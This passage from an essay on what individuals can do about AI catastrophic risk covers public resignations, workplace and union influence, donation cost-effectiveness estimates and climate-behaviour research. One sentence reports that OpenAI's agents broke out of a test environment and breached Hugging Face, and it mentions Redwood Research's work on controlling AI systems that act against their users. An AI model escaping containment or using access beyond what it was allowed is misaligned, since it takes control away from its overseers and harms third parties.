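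Daniel Kokotajlo's departure that spring had a clearer result. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, although he believed he would lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. After the journalist Kelsey Piper reported on the agreements in Vox, OpenAI released former employees from them and said it would not take back their shares. Kokotajlo later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence ends in disaster. 80,000 Hours says millions of people have read it, including Vice President JD Vance. He could hardly have published it as freely while working at OpenAI.

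Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026, which prompted the calls for action in Congress, made AI risk much more prominent in public debate (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*). Earlier researchers had left with similar warnings, but this time important staff who were still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the message (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Their endorsement made Coxon harder to dismiss, since a company could call its critics disgruntled if they had all left, or keep criticism private if it was only raised internally.

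Public resignations probably lose value as they become common, because the press has less reason to report the twentieth than the first. A coordinated departure could work differently, by leaving a company unable to replace its staff. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed Sam Altman, and he was back within five days. They wanted to reinstate a chief executive, not slow AI development, and many had shares to protect. Staff demanding caution would be acting against their financial interests. Still, the episode shows that employees acting together can reverse a major board decision.

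Hardly any ordinary people have a job at a frontier developer to resign from. Taking one in order to resign later would be a poor plan, because the work does harm in the meantime and the resignation may go unnoticed as a warning.

### Influence without changing jobs

Most people will keep the jobs they have. Kristian Nielsen, Kimberly Nicholas and three colleagues argued in Nature Energy in 2021 that research on emissions had focused too much on people as consumers. People also affect emissions as investors, role models, members of organisations and citizens. The article concerns people with high incomes or status, who have more influence in all five roles. It describes how that influence works but does not measure how much each role achieves. It does explain why someone whose purchases hardly affect emissions may still have an important influence on them at work.

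People can try to reduce AI risk from their existing job without retraining, and replaceability is often less of a problem. Someone else could do a procurement officer's ordinary work, but probably wouldn't ask how an AI supplier tests for dangerous behaviour.

Employees of AI companies have the best record of changing what those companies do. In 2018, about 4,000 people at Google, roughly one in 20 of its workforce, signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and around a dozen resigned. Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. Google depended on researchers whom competitors were eager to hire, so even a small minority was hard to ignore.

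Palantir took over much of Google's work on Project Maven, so the programme continued, and in 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. Companies can be replaced, as workers can, so a campaign against a dangerous training run would face the same problem if a rival could carry out a similar run soon afterwards. Staff may also lose bargaining power as AI takes over more of their work, which is a reason to use that power early.

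Outside the AI industry, the direct evidence is thinner, and the chains from a person's job to the risk differ.

Civil servants write the rules that companies have to follow and the advice that ministers read. In the lobbying experiments, a legislature's own nonpartisan employee seemed to sway lawmakers more than outside lobbyists did, which suggests that such work can matter. The employee's influence depended on being impartial, so an official who used the post to campaign might lose that influence. Officials can still make sure that a minister hears about a risk, that a draft law defines its terms clearly and that a regulator has enough staff to enforce it.

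Piper's reporting on OpenAI's exit agreements is one of the clearest cases of someone outside the industry changing a developer's conduct. Few journalists will get a story like that, but a local reporter can ask a candidate which AI bill they support and print the answer, which informs voters and commits the candidate to a position they may have to defend.

Teachers reach many people over a career, and the German school strikes suggest that young people can influence their parents' votes. But those pupils had joined a movement, and nobody has tested whether lessons about AI risk change what pupils or parents do. Teachers also have a duty to treat political disputes fairly. Teaching pupils how AI systems work and why experts disagree about them is worthwhile, but there is no evidence yet that it reduces catastrophic risk.

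Union members can bargain over AI. American film and television writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract under which studios cannot require them to use AI or treat its output as a writer's work. The contract protected jobs and pay but did not limit what AI developers could build. A union has more influence on catastrophic risk through politics, because lawmakers already know its lobbyists and its members vote. A member who persuades their union to support a specific bill on frontier developers brings the union's staff, money and local branches to the campaign for that bill.

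Professionals who choose software or write their employer's AI policy can also put conditions on suppliers. A hospital, bank or university could refuse to buy from a developer that does not publish safety tests or admit independent evaluators. Developers earn a large part of their revenue from business customers, so they would have reason to take seriously a condition shared by many of them. One employer's rule will do little alone, and most workplace AI policies deal with privacy and accuracy, which are not directly connected to an AI escaping human control. The rule is more useful if a professional association adopts it for all its members, and someone in the profession is much better placed to propose that than an outside campaigner.

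## Cost estimates: what a private donation can buy

People who keep their present jobs can still pay someone else to work on AI risk. Whether that does more good than a letter or a march depends on how much the money lowers the chance of catastrophe. A cost-effectiveness estimate divides this into three parts:

risk reduction per dollar = work per dollar × results per unit of work × risk reduction per result.

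A donation to a campaign group might pay for an adviser's hours, and the result might be a lawmaker's signature. Salaries give the cost of those hours, and past campaigns give a rough idea of how many hours a signature takes. Any estimate of how much a signature or a law reduces the risk is nearly all judgement, because nobody can observe a change in the chance of something that hasn't happened.

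### A candidate for Congress

The most detailed public estimate concerns Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored New York's RAISE Act. Bores announced a run for the US House of Representatives on October 20, 2025. Neyman's *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, published the same day, estimated what a donation would achieve. The district is so Democratic that the winner of the party's primary would almost certainly win the seat.

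Neyman assumed that $300 of campaign spending wins one vote. This was three times a rule of thumb from people who work on campaigns, because New York is expensive. On that basis, $300,000 buys 1,000 votes, or about 1 percent of the expected turnout. Neyman's simplest model had three serious candidates and a winning margin equally likely to be anything up to 30 percentage points. The chance of Bores losing by less than one point was then

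(1/30) × (2/3) × (1/2) = 1/90.

The three factors are the chance of such a narrow margin, the chance that Bores is one of the top two, and the chance that he is the loser. In a more careful model, the chance of losing by fewer than 1,000 votes was 1.6 percent. Raising the chance of victory by one percentage point would therefore cost $300,000 ÷ 1.6, or about $190,000. Neyman divided this by 2.5 because first-day donations attract endorsements, then raised the result by about a tenth because a well-funded Bores would provoke more spending by opponents, which gave a final figure of $85,000 per percentage point.

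In *Epistemic spot check*, Dickens rebuilt the model and found its structure reasonable but its estimate too precise. Neyman had given about a 50% chance that the true cost was between $40,000 and $170,000. Dickens's equivalent range, for slightly later donations, was $36,000 to $380,000. Most of the uncertainty came from the cost of a vote, and two other inputs were "completely made up".

The estimates so far cover only the chance of winning. Neyman guessed that having Bores in Congress would lower existential risk by 1 in 5,000, which would mean that $1,000 donated on launch day lowered it by about 1 in 40 million. In the earlier example of a letter to a legislator, a state law restraining frontier developers lowered the risk by 1 in 10,000, so Neyman's guess makes one new House member worth two such laws. Someone who thought a member was worth a tenth of a law would estimate that the same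 $1,000 lowered the risk by 1 in 850 million. One commenter questioned whether electing Bores would lower the risk rather than raise it, because he had praised a safety bill as a way to win the AI race.

The estimate also changed as the race went on. In *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, written two months before the primary, Neyman calculated that $3,500 would win about five votes and raise the chance of victory by just over 0.01 percentage points. By then the campaign had more money, and donations no longer helped it attract endorsements.

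Bores lost in June 2026. That doesn't refute Neyman, who had never put Bores's chances above 30 percent. The winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). The benefit of electing Bores would therefore have been only the difference between him and Lasher, which is probably much smaller than the difference between Bores and an opponent of regulation.

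The link between money and votes is uncertain too. Leading the Future, a super PAC that Greg Brockman helped fund, spent about $2.5 million on attack ads against Bores, but Neyman thinks the publicity improved Bores's chances. Fortune (2026) reported that by late June, AI super PACs on both sides had spent more than $50 million on 35 elections and had gotten very little in return.

### The climate precedent

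The last step is easier for climate donors, because they can at least count tonnes of carbon dioxide. The Clean Air Task Force is an American group that campaigns for clean energy policy. Founders Pledge, a nonprofit that advises entrepreneurs on giving, estimated that a dollar given to the group would prevent 3.41 tonnes of emissions, with a plausible range from 0.182 to 31.4, according to *Founders Pledge’s Climate Change Fund might be more cost-effective*. *Cost-effectiveness of climate change interventions* puts the same estimates at $0.29 a tonne in the realistic case, $5.50 in the pessimistic one and $0.03 in the optimistic one.

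Living without a car saves about 2.4 tonnes a year. A donation to the policy group would save as much for 70 cents in the realistic case and $13 in the pessimistic one. People can also buy personal offsets, which pay somebody else to cut or absorb emissions, for instance by planting trees. If an offset costs $20 a tonne, it costs about 70 times as much per tonne as donating to the policy group in the realistic case, and nearly four times as much in the pessimistic one.

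Critics think the pessimistic case was still too optimistic. Part of the estimate depends on 45Q, an American tax credit for capturing carbon and storing it underground. *Climate recommendations in EA* argues that without the credit, cheaper wind and solar power might have replaced the coal plants it helps keep open. The credit would then raise emissions, and money spent supporting it would do harm. Johannes Ackva, who manages Founders Pledge's climate fund, also thinks the analysis greatly understated the uncertainty in both directions. AI donors face the same doubts about whether a policy helps, and they have no unit comparable to tonnes of carbon for measuring its effect.

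### Who pays for AI safety

Most AI safety funding comes from a few very rich people. *AI safety funder bulletin* collects figures for the main funders, though many of these figures are best guesses.

| Funder | Given to AI safety in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
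| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. It provided nearly three-quarters of the listed total in 2025 and should provide a little over half in 2026. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* argues that the number of funders matters less than how much grantees rely on the largest one. If Coefficient turns down a project that needs a large grant, few other funders could provide it.

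The new money will make the field less dependent on one couple but more dependent on AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy of all kinds if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out that the budget for checking on AI companies would then rise and fall with their share prices.

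### What a small donor can add

A $1,000 gift is 1/400,000 of what Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025, so it is unlikely to matter much if it goes to the same groups. It can matter more where large funders can't or won't give.

An American citizen or permanent resident may give a candidate for Congress up to $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election. Coefficient's political arm could pay a super PAC to support the candidate, but could not donate to the candidate directly. Candidates prefer direct donations, known as "hard money", according to Astral Codex Ten's *Tech PACs are closing in on the almonds*. They can spend hard money on staff and events, while a super PAC can't coordinate its advertising with the campaign. Support from a super PAC can also embarrass a candidate. When Public First backed Bores, his opponents accused him of being beholden to billionaires,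 according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* (2026).

Most of the hard money Transformer traced did not come from ordinary people. Anthropic employees gave more than $880,000 by the end of March 2026, and the median donor among them gave $6,500. But someone who gives $100 can also tell the candidate why. *Consider donating to AI safety champion Scott Wiener* asked readers to donate through a special link that identified them as people who cared about AI safety. Even modest donors get meetings with congressional officials more easily, so a donor's stated reason for giving may matter as much as the amount.

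Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, won a seat in Congress in November, according to CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026). At least $18 million in spending supported him, compared with $5 million for his opponent (Zhou and Gilman, *Scott Wiener’s experience, money, head start put Connie Chan in a hole*, 2026). Any single small donation probably had little effect on the result.

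Political donations are public, and Neyman believes the Trump administration screens some job applicants for donations to Democrats. He therefore advises most AI safety researchers who haven't recently made such donations not to give small sums like $250. Someone with no plans to work for the federal government risks much less by donating.

Small donors can also support groups that large funders dislike. In 2024, PauseAI US received nothing in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round and had only enough money to last until the end of the year, so it appealed to the public (PauseAI US, 2024). PauseAI estimates its total resources since 2023 at $600,000, so a $1,000 donation equals 1/600 of that total. PauseAI also says that a member of the European Parliament agreed with its arguments but could not act on them without public support. Donations of $20 from 5,000 people are better evidence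 of such support than $100,000 from a single donor.

### Advocacy or technical research

Dickens argues that private donors should favour advocacy for new policies. AI companies and foundations already spend heavily on technical research, and he estimates that work on getting policies adopted receives less than a tenth as much money as research. He also thinks researchers are nowhere near solving alignment, whereas California's SB 1047 needed only the governor's signature to become law.

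In 2024 he had built a rough model in which a dollar for policy did about three times as much good as a dollar for technical research. The advantage disappeared if alignment had a nearly 50% chance of being solved without government action. He chose policy before he built the model, and he acknowledges how much depends on intuition. In *Where I am donating in 2025*, he calls advocacy for a pause the least bad plan and admits that he has no strong argument for it.

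Berger, who favors building technical capacity, told Semafor that philanthropy is well placed to pay for guardrails because governments move slowly and AI companies shouldn't regulate themselves. Coefficient gave $36.6 million to Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be working against their users. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and breached the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI asked Redwood and METR to help investigate. Redwood could respond because a donor had already paid for its expertise. Similarly, a law requiring outside inspections would do little without people able to carry them out.

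Both arguments can be right about the field as a whole. But for someone with $1,000, the size of existing grants is a reason to favour advocacy, since the money would be a far smaller share of Redwood's budget than of PauseAI's.

### What $1,000 buys

ControlAI wants $50 million a year to pursue an international ban on superintelligence, according to PulseAugur's *ControlAI seeks $50M yearly budget to ban superintelligent AI development*. That budget is for a much larger campaign than the one that recruited 125 British lawmakers, so it can't be used to calculate a cost per signatory. A rough estimate can be made from staff time. ControlAI's advisers spent about 65 hours on each signature. If an adviser costs $100,000 a year for 2,000 hours of work, or $50 an hour, each signature costs about $3,250, and $1,000 buys 20 hours, or about a third of a signature. If managers, software and publicity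 double the cost, $1,000 buys about a sixth.

Suppose that the 125 signatures together raise the chance of a British law by one percentage point, and that the law would lower the risk by 1 in 10,000.

| Use of $1,000 | Immediate result | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bores's campaign, launch day | 0.012 points more chance of winning | 1 in 40 million |
| Bores's campaign, two months before the primary | 0.003 points more chance of winning | 1 in 170 million |
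| An adviser who briefs British lawmakers | A third of a signature | 1 in 400 million |

The first two rows use Neyman's guess about the value of electing Bores, and the third uses a different guess about a different law. If the signatures raised the chance of the law by ten points, the adviser would match the launch-day donation. The table is therefore a poor guide to which group deserves the money. It suggests that $1,000 and one well-targeted letter, at one in 100 million, may be worth similar amounts, so a donor has no reason to skip the letter.

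### Earning to give

Some people earn to give, meaning they take or keep a well-paid job so they can donate much of their income. In *Greg Colbourn’s Shortform*, Colbourn announced donations of $180,000 to PauseAI's global and American organisations. That is nearly a third of what PauseAI says it has had since 2023. Six-figure gifts look insignificant against the field's total budget, and one reply suggested that Open Philanthropy's spending was the reason.

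Someone who earns $80,000 and donates a tenth of it could pay for 160 hours of an adviser's time each year, while volunteering for an hour a week provides about 50 hours. But giving time can sometimes be worth more than giving money. Neyman guessed that an hour spent talking to acquaintances in Bores's district might win one vote, which would have cost the campaign $700 by then.

Earning to give at a frontier developer is harder to justify. Suppose an employee donates $250,000 a year, and $100 million of good donations lowers the risk by 0.01 percentage points, a threshold that a commenter on Neyman's post had seen others use. The employee's donations then lower the risk by one in 4 million. If the company adds one percentage point of risk each year and has 5,000 equally responsible employees, each adds one in 500,000, eight times as much as the donations remove. But if a replacement would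 do nine-tenths as much harm, the employee adds only one in 5 million, and the donations slightly outweigh it. Anyone relying on this argument would need to be very sure that a replacement would do nearly as much harm.

### How a donation can fail

Another donor may have been about to pay. Dickens named Palisade Research, a group that demonstrates dangerous AI behaviour, among his top five candidates for donations in 2024. A commenter on *Where I am donating in 2024* replied that Open Philanthropy had recently recommended a grant to it. If a private gift makes a foundation's grant smaller, the effect is

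effect of the gift = extra work at the chosen group + whatever the foundation funds with the money it saves.

In the extreme case, the first term is zero, and the donor has in effect given $1,000 to the foundation's next choice. Donors can reduce this risk with little effort by asking a group what it would do with another $1,000 and which funders have turned it down.

A donation may also increase the risk it was meant to reduce. Dickens thinks much past advocacy backfired because telling people how important AI would be encouraged them to build it. American limits on AI could help reckless developers elsewhere, though he thinks international cooperation can avoid this.

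Donors can't easily get a neutral opinion on any of this. Neyman planned to give Bores the legal maximum and later rated donations to the campaign about 25 times better than donations to standard AI safety charities. Dickens checked Neyman's arithmetic but comes from the same community of donors. Transformer, which reported on the hard money, discloses that Coefficient is its main donor. People in a movement often know its groups best, so their estimates are worth reading, but they tend to share assumptions about how much a law or a politician can reduce the risk. A donor can test how much an estimate depends on those assumptions by using a much smaller number for the risk reduction in the last step. If the donation then looks no better than giving to an ordinary charity, the case for it depends on trusting the evaluator's judgement.

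## Surveys of people who act: which actions feel effective

Most people choose actions that feel effective, and few first work out the cost of reducing risk by a percentage point. For climate change, researchers can check those impressions against measured emissions savings.

Attari, DeKay, Davidson and colleagues (2010), in *Public perception of energy consumption and savings*, asked 505 Americans what was the most effective thing they could do to save energy. Most named cutting back, such as by switching off lights or driving less. Experts recommend buying efficient appliances and bulbs, which keep saving energy without further effort. Participants also underestimated how much energy 15 activities used or saved, by a factor of 2.8 on average. Lesic, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2018), in *Consumers’ perceptions of energy use and energy savings*, found across 14 studies that people overestimated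 the electricity used by small appliances and underestimated that used by large ones.

The question about what "you" could do may make people look more ignorant than they are. A follow-up, *Energy conservation goals*, found that people choose easy actions for themselves and recommend hard ones to others, partly because they know what they already do and what prevents them from doing more. A tenant who mentions turning off the lights may know that insulation saves more but be unable to install it.

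Seth Wynes, Jiaying Zhao and Simon Donner tested 965 North Americans on the climate impact of personal choices. *Carbon footprints are hard to understand* (2020) reports that when asked for the single most effective way to cut their emissions, many people sensibly said driving less, but many also said recycling, which is not a good answer. Few mentioned flying, although a return flight from Los Angeles to Hong Kong adds over four tonnes of emissions. In a ranking task, four in five underestimated the effect of flying and more than half overestimated that of reusable grocery bags, according to UBC Geography, the department where Wynes and Donner worked. People who cared more about the climate or had more education were no better at comparing actions, but people who were good with numbers did better.

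Participants also rarely mentioned voting or other political action. Stanford University cites an estimate that one vote in a recent Canadian national election could do more than 20 times as much for the climate as skipping a long flight. Such estimates depend on how much the parties' policies differ, but this one suggests that the most effective action may be one people don't think of as climate action.

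### Recycling comes first

In 2021, Ipsos asked 21,011 adults in 30 countries and territories which three of nine choices would most reduce the emissions of someone in a rich country. *Perils of Perception 2021* compares their answers with the savings that Wynes and Nicholas had estimated.

| Choice | Put it in their top three | Tonnes saved a year |
|---|---|---|
| Recycling as much as possible | 59% | 0.2 |
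| Buying only renewable energy | 49% | 1.5 |
| Switching to an electric or hybrid car | 41% | 1.1 |
| Replacing old light bulbs | 36% | 0.1 |
| Drying clothes on a line | 26% | 0.2 |
| Skipping one long flight | 21% | 1.6 |
| Living without a car | 17% | 2.4 |
| Eating a plant-based diet | 14% | 0.8 |
| Having one fewer child | 11% | 58.6 |

The correlation between the two rankings is −0.5, or about −0.3 without the disputable figure for children. A random ranking would have been more accurate on average, yet 69 percent of respondents said they understood what they needed to do.

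Surveys that ask for several answers may exaggerate the confusion. In the Scottish Government's *Scottish Climate Survey 2024 to 2025*, 62 percent of respondents put recycling among the four most effective actions, while 22 percent chose avoiding flights and 15 percent chose eating less meat and dairy. But when respondents ranked their four choices, walking, cycling or taking public transport instead of driving came first most often (20 percent), followed by home insulation (19 percent) and recycling (16 percent). Recycling seems to come readily to mind, even for people who think another action is more effective.

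Herberz and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological barriers to improving carbon competence*, looked for the causes of these mistakes in three studies with 2,924 people. They propose that people judge an action as more effective if it comes to mind easily, which favours actions often discussed in schools and newspapers. They also propose that people rate the things they already do more highly because they like to think well of themselves. The second pattern could also arise because people take up habits they already believe in. According to the University of Geneva, where Herberz works, people with strong environmental values tended to overestimate how effective climate actions are in general.

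Herberz and colleagues tried two ways to correct these mistakes. They gave some participants a list of high-impact actions, and taught others the rule of thumb that actions that take more effort, time or money, and that fewer people perform, tend to save more. Both methods only partly improved people's estimates, and some people benefited much more than others.

That rule would be a poor guide to AI risk. Hunger strikes are among the rarest and most demanding actions, yet none has led to a documented change in a developer's conduct, while a letter to an undecided legislator about an obscure amendment takes an hour and might achieve more. The tendency to favour actions that come easily to mind probably does carry over to AI risk. It would make people overrate marches, boycotts and resignations, which get into the news, compared with committee hearings, which usually don't. A campaigner could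 also spend years on an ineffective action without finding out, because AI risk has no measure comparable to tonnes of emissions.

### Stopping after the first step

A weak action does more damage if it stops people from looking for a better one. The psychologist Elke Weber thinks this often happens and calls it single-action bias. *Seeing Is Believing* (Weber, 2020) traces the idea to a study of how Illinois farmers responded to the prospect of climate change. According to Financial Advisor, some farmers favoured a government policy, some planned to change how they farmed, and others looked for financial protection. None thought of combining these responses.

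Weber's explanation is that people act because a threat makes them anxious. Their first action relieves the anxiety, even if it hardly reduces the threat, so they stop looking for other things to do.

Moral licensing depends on having done something good, whereas single-action bias depends on having been afraid. A farmer who buys crop insurance earns no moral credit but may still stop thinking about drought. If licensing is about reputation, it should be strongest when other people are watching, while relief from fear should have the same effect in private. Licensing could also excuse unrelated bad behaviour, while relief should affect only what a person does about the same threat.

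People may also stop acting because they feel they have done their fair share, even if they are as worried as ever. EDF's *Obs'COP 24, what can we learn from this international climate survey?* gives that feeling as the reason people across 30 countries are less willing than before to change how they live.

The farmers' answers are weak evidence for Weber's explanation. Farmers may have chosen a single response because it suited the farm or because they could afford only one. A good test would measure anxiety before and after the first action and check whether the people whose anxiety fell most took the fewest further actions.

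Noll, Filatova and Need (2022), in *One and done?*, come closer to testing the behaviour, though not the anxiety behind it. They surveyed 4,688 households in flood-prone cities in the United States, China, Indonesia and the Netherlands about eight changes to the home, such as raising the ground floor or installing a pump. Single-action bias suggests that households that had already made one change would plan fewer others. The number of past changes predicted little by itself. But when the analysis accounted for the other changes a household was planning, each past change raised the odds of planning a particular new one by 30 to 100 percent, depending on the change.

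This doesn't refute the bias, because households in the most dangerous places have more reason both to act and to plan further action, which could hide a loss of motivation. Building work is also cheaper when a household does several jobs together, and households may not do what they plan. The Australian panel study of climate habits is better evidence, and it found no sign that people worried less after doing more. Relief could still stop someone from taking a second step for a few days, while they are still thinking about the subject. But there is little evidence that single-action bias has a lasting effect on behaviour.

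### What acting does for the person who acts

Psychologists have studied the link between anxiety and action mostly through "eco-anxiety", a chronic fear of environmental doom. *How Does Eco-Anxiety Relate to Pro-Environmental Behavior?* (2026) combined 60 results from 20 studies with 34,206 participants. The average correlation between anxiety and action was 0.24. If both follow bell curves, about 58 percent of people with above-average anxiety also take more action than average, compared with 50 percent if the two were unrelated.

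The correlation was stronger for public action such as activism (0.36) than for private habits (0.22). It also varied so much that the true correlation in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.22 to 0.61. The spread implies that it would be negative about one time in six, meaning that more anxious people in that setting do less.

None of this shows that anxiety makes people act. Activists may become more anxious because they read more about disasters. People who see themselves as environmentalists may both worry more and do more, without either causing the other. And if worry leads to action while action relieves worry, two strong effects could offset each other and produce a correlation near zero. Of the 60 results, 53 come from studies that questioned people only once, which cannot show whether the anxiety or the action came first. The other seven had a similar average, 0.28.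 Following people over time helps establish the order of events, but it doesn't rule out a common cause.

In one study, the link between anxiety and action was stronger among people who had more hope and less despair. In another, people's belief in their own ability to change things accounted for part of the link. Both results fit the common-sense view that frightened people act if they can see something worth doing, but they are also correlations.

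Collective action may also protect people's mental health. For *Climate change anxiety and mental health* (2022), Sarah Schwartz and colleagues surveyed 284 American students. Students with more climate anxiety also had more symptoms of depression, but only if they took no part in collective action. Individual action made no such difference. Perhaps working with others gives people company and a sense of purpose. But depression saps the energy people need to go to meetings, so the anxious students who were still active may have been the ones who weren't depressed to begin with.

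### Whether relief is worth having

If collective action does make people feel better, that is a benefit in itself, and it could also reduce risk indirectly by keeping them active:

total effect = effect per year × years active.

Suppose a volunteer gives 50 hours a year to a campaign and spends 10 of them at social evenings that influence nobody, leaving 40 useful hours. The evenings can still be worthwhile, because a volunteer who despairs and quits contributes nothing. They make up for the lost hours if they keep the volunteer active at least 25 percent longer, for example five years instead of four. Nobody has measured how much longer they keep volunteers active, but 25 percent is a small increase.

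Weber's advice fits this argument. She thinks fear and guilt get attention but are bad at sustaining effort, because people want to escape unpleasant feelings quickly. She recommends letting people look forward to feeling proud of being part of the solution, which she says has worked better in laboratory tests and conservation campaigns. This is awkward for groups whose main message is that everyone may die, but they can still describe the danger and then offer work that people will be proud of.

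Useless actions can bring as much relief as useful ones. Feeling better after sharing a post gives someone no reason to check whether anyone in power saw it. Relief is therefore a good reason to involve other people and build in small successes when an action already has some chance of working. It doesn't justify the action itself, except as a way of coping, which is a respectable reason to act as long as nobody mistakes it for reducing risk.

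### Feeling powerless

In early 2026, Ipsos' *People and Climate Change* (2026) surveyed 23,704 adults in 31 countries. On average, 61 percent agreed that people like them would be failing future generations if they did not act now. Agreement had fallen since 2021 in all 26 countries that Ipsos surveyed in both years. Ipsos attributes this to exhaustion and a growing sense of powerlessness.

The answers can also be read more hopefully. Only 25 percent thought it was too late to do anything, 52 percent disagreed that changing their behaviour was pointless, and 59 percent wanted their country to do more. People who stop blaming themselves may have given up, or they may have concluded that governments matter more than households, as the evidence suggests.

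Surveys on AI measure worry much more often than they measure what worried people do about it. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that nearly six in ten American adults felt they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives, and just over half wanted more control. This concerns uses such as chatbots and job applications. A person could feel helpless about those uses and still believe a letter to a senator might make AI development safer, or the reverse.

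Campaign records give a rough idea of how many worried people act. The 38 percent of Americans who told Quinnipiac they were very concerned about human survival would be about 100 million adults. Even if all 30,000 people who had written to politicians through ControlAI's tools by early 2026 were American, they would be about one in 3,000 of the very concerned. Others will have written on their own or through other groups, but the total would have to be many times larger to be more than a tiny share.

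Single-action bias is therefore a minor problem for AI campaigns at present, because it can affect only people who have already acted. If one in a hundred of those 100 million people wrote a single letter and then did nothing more about AI, a million people would still have written.
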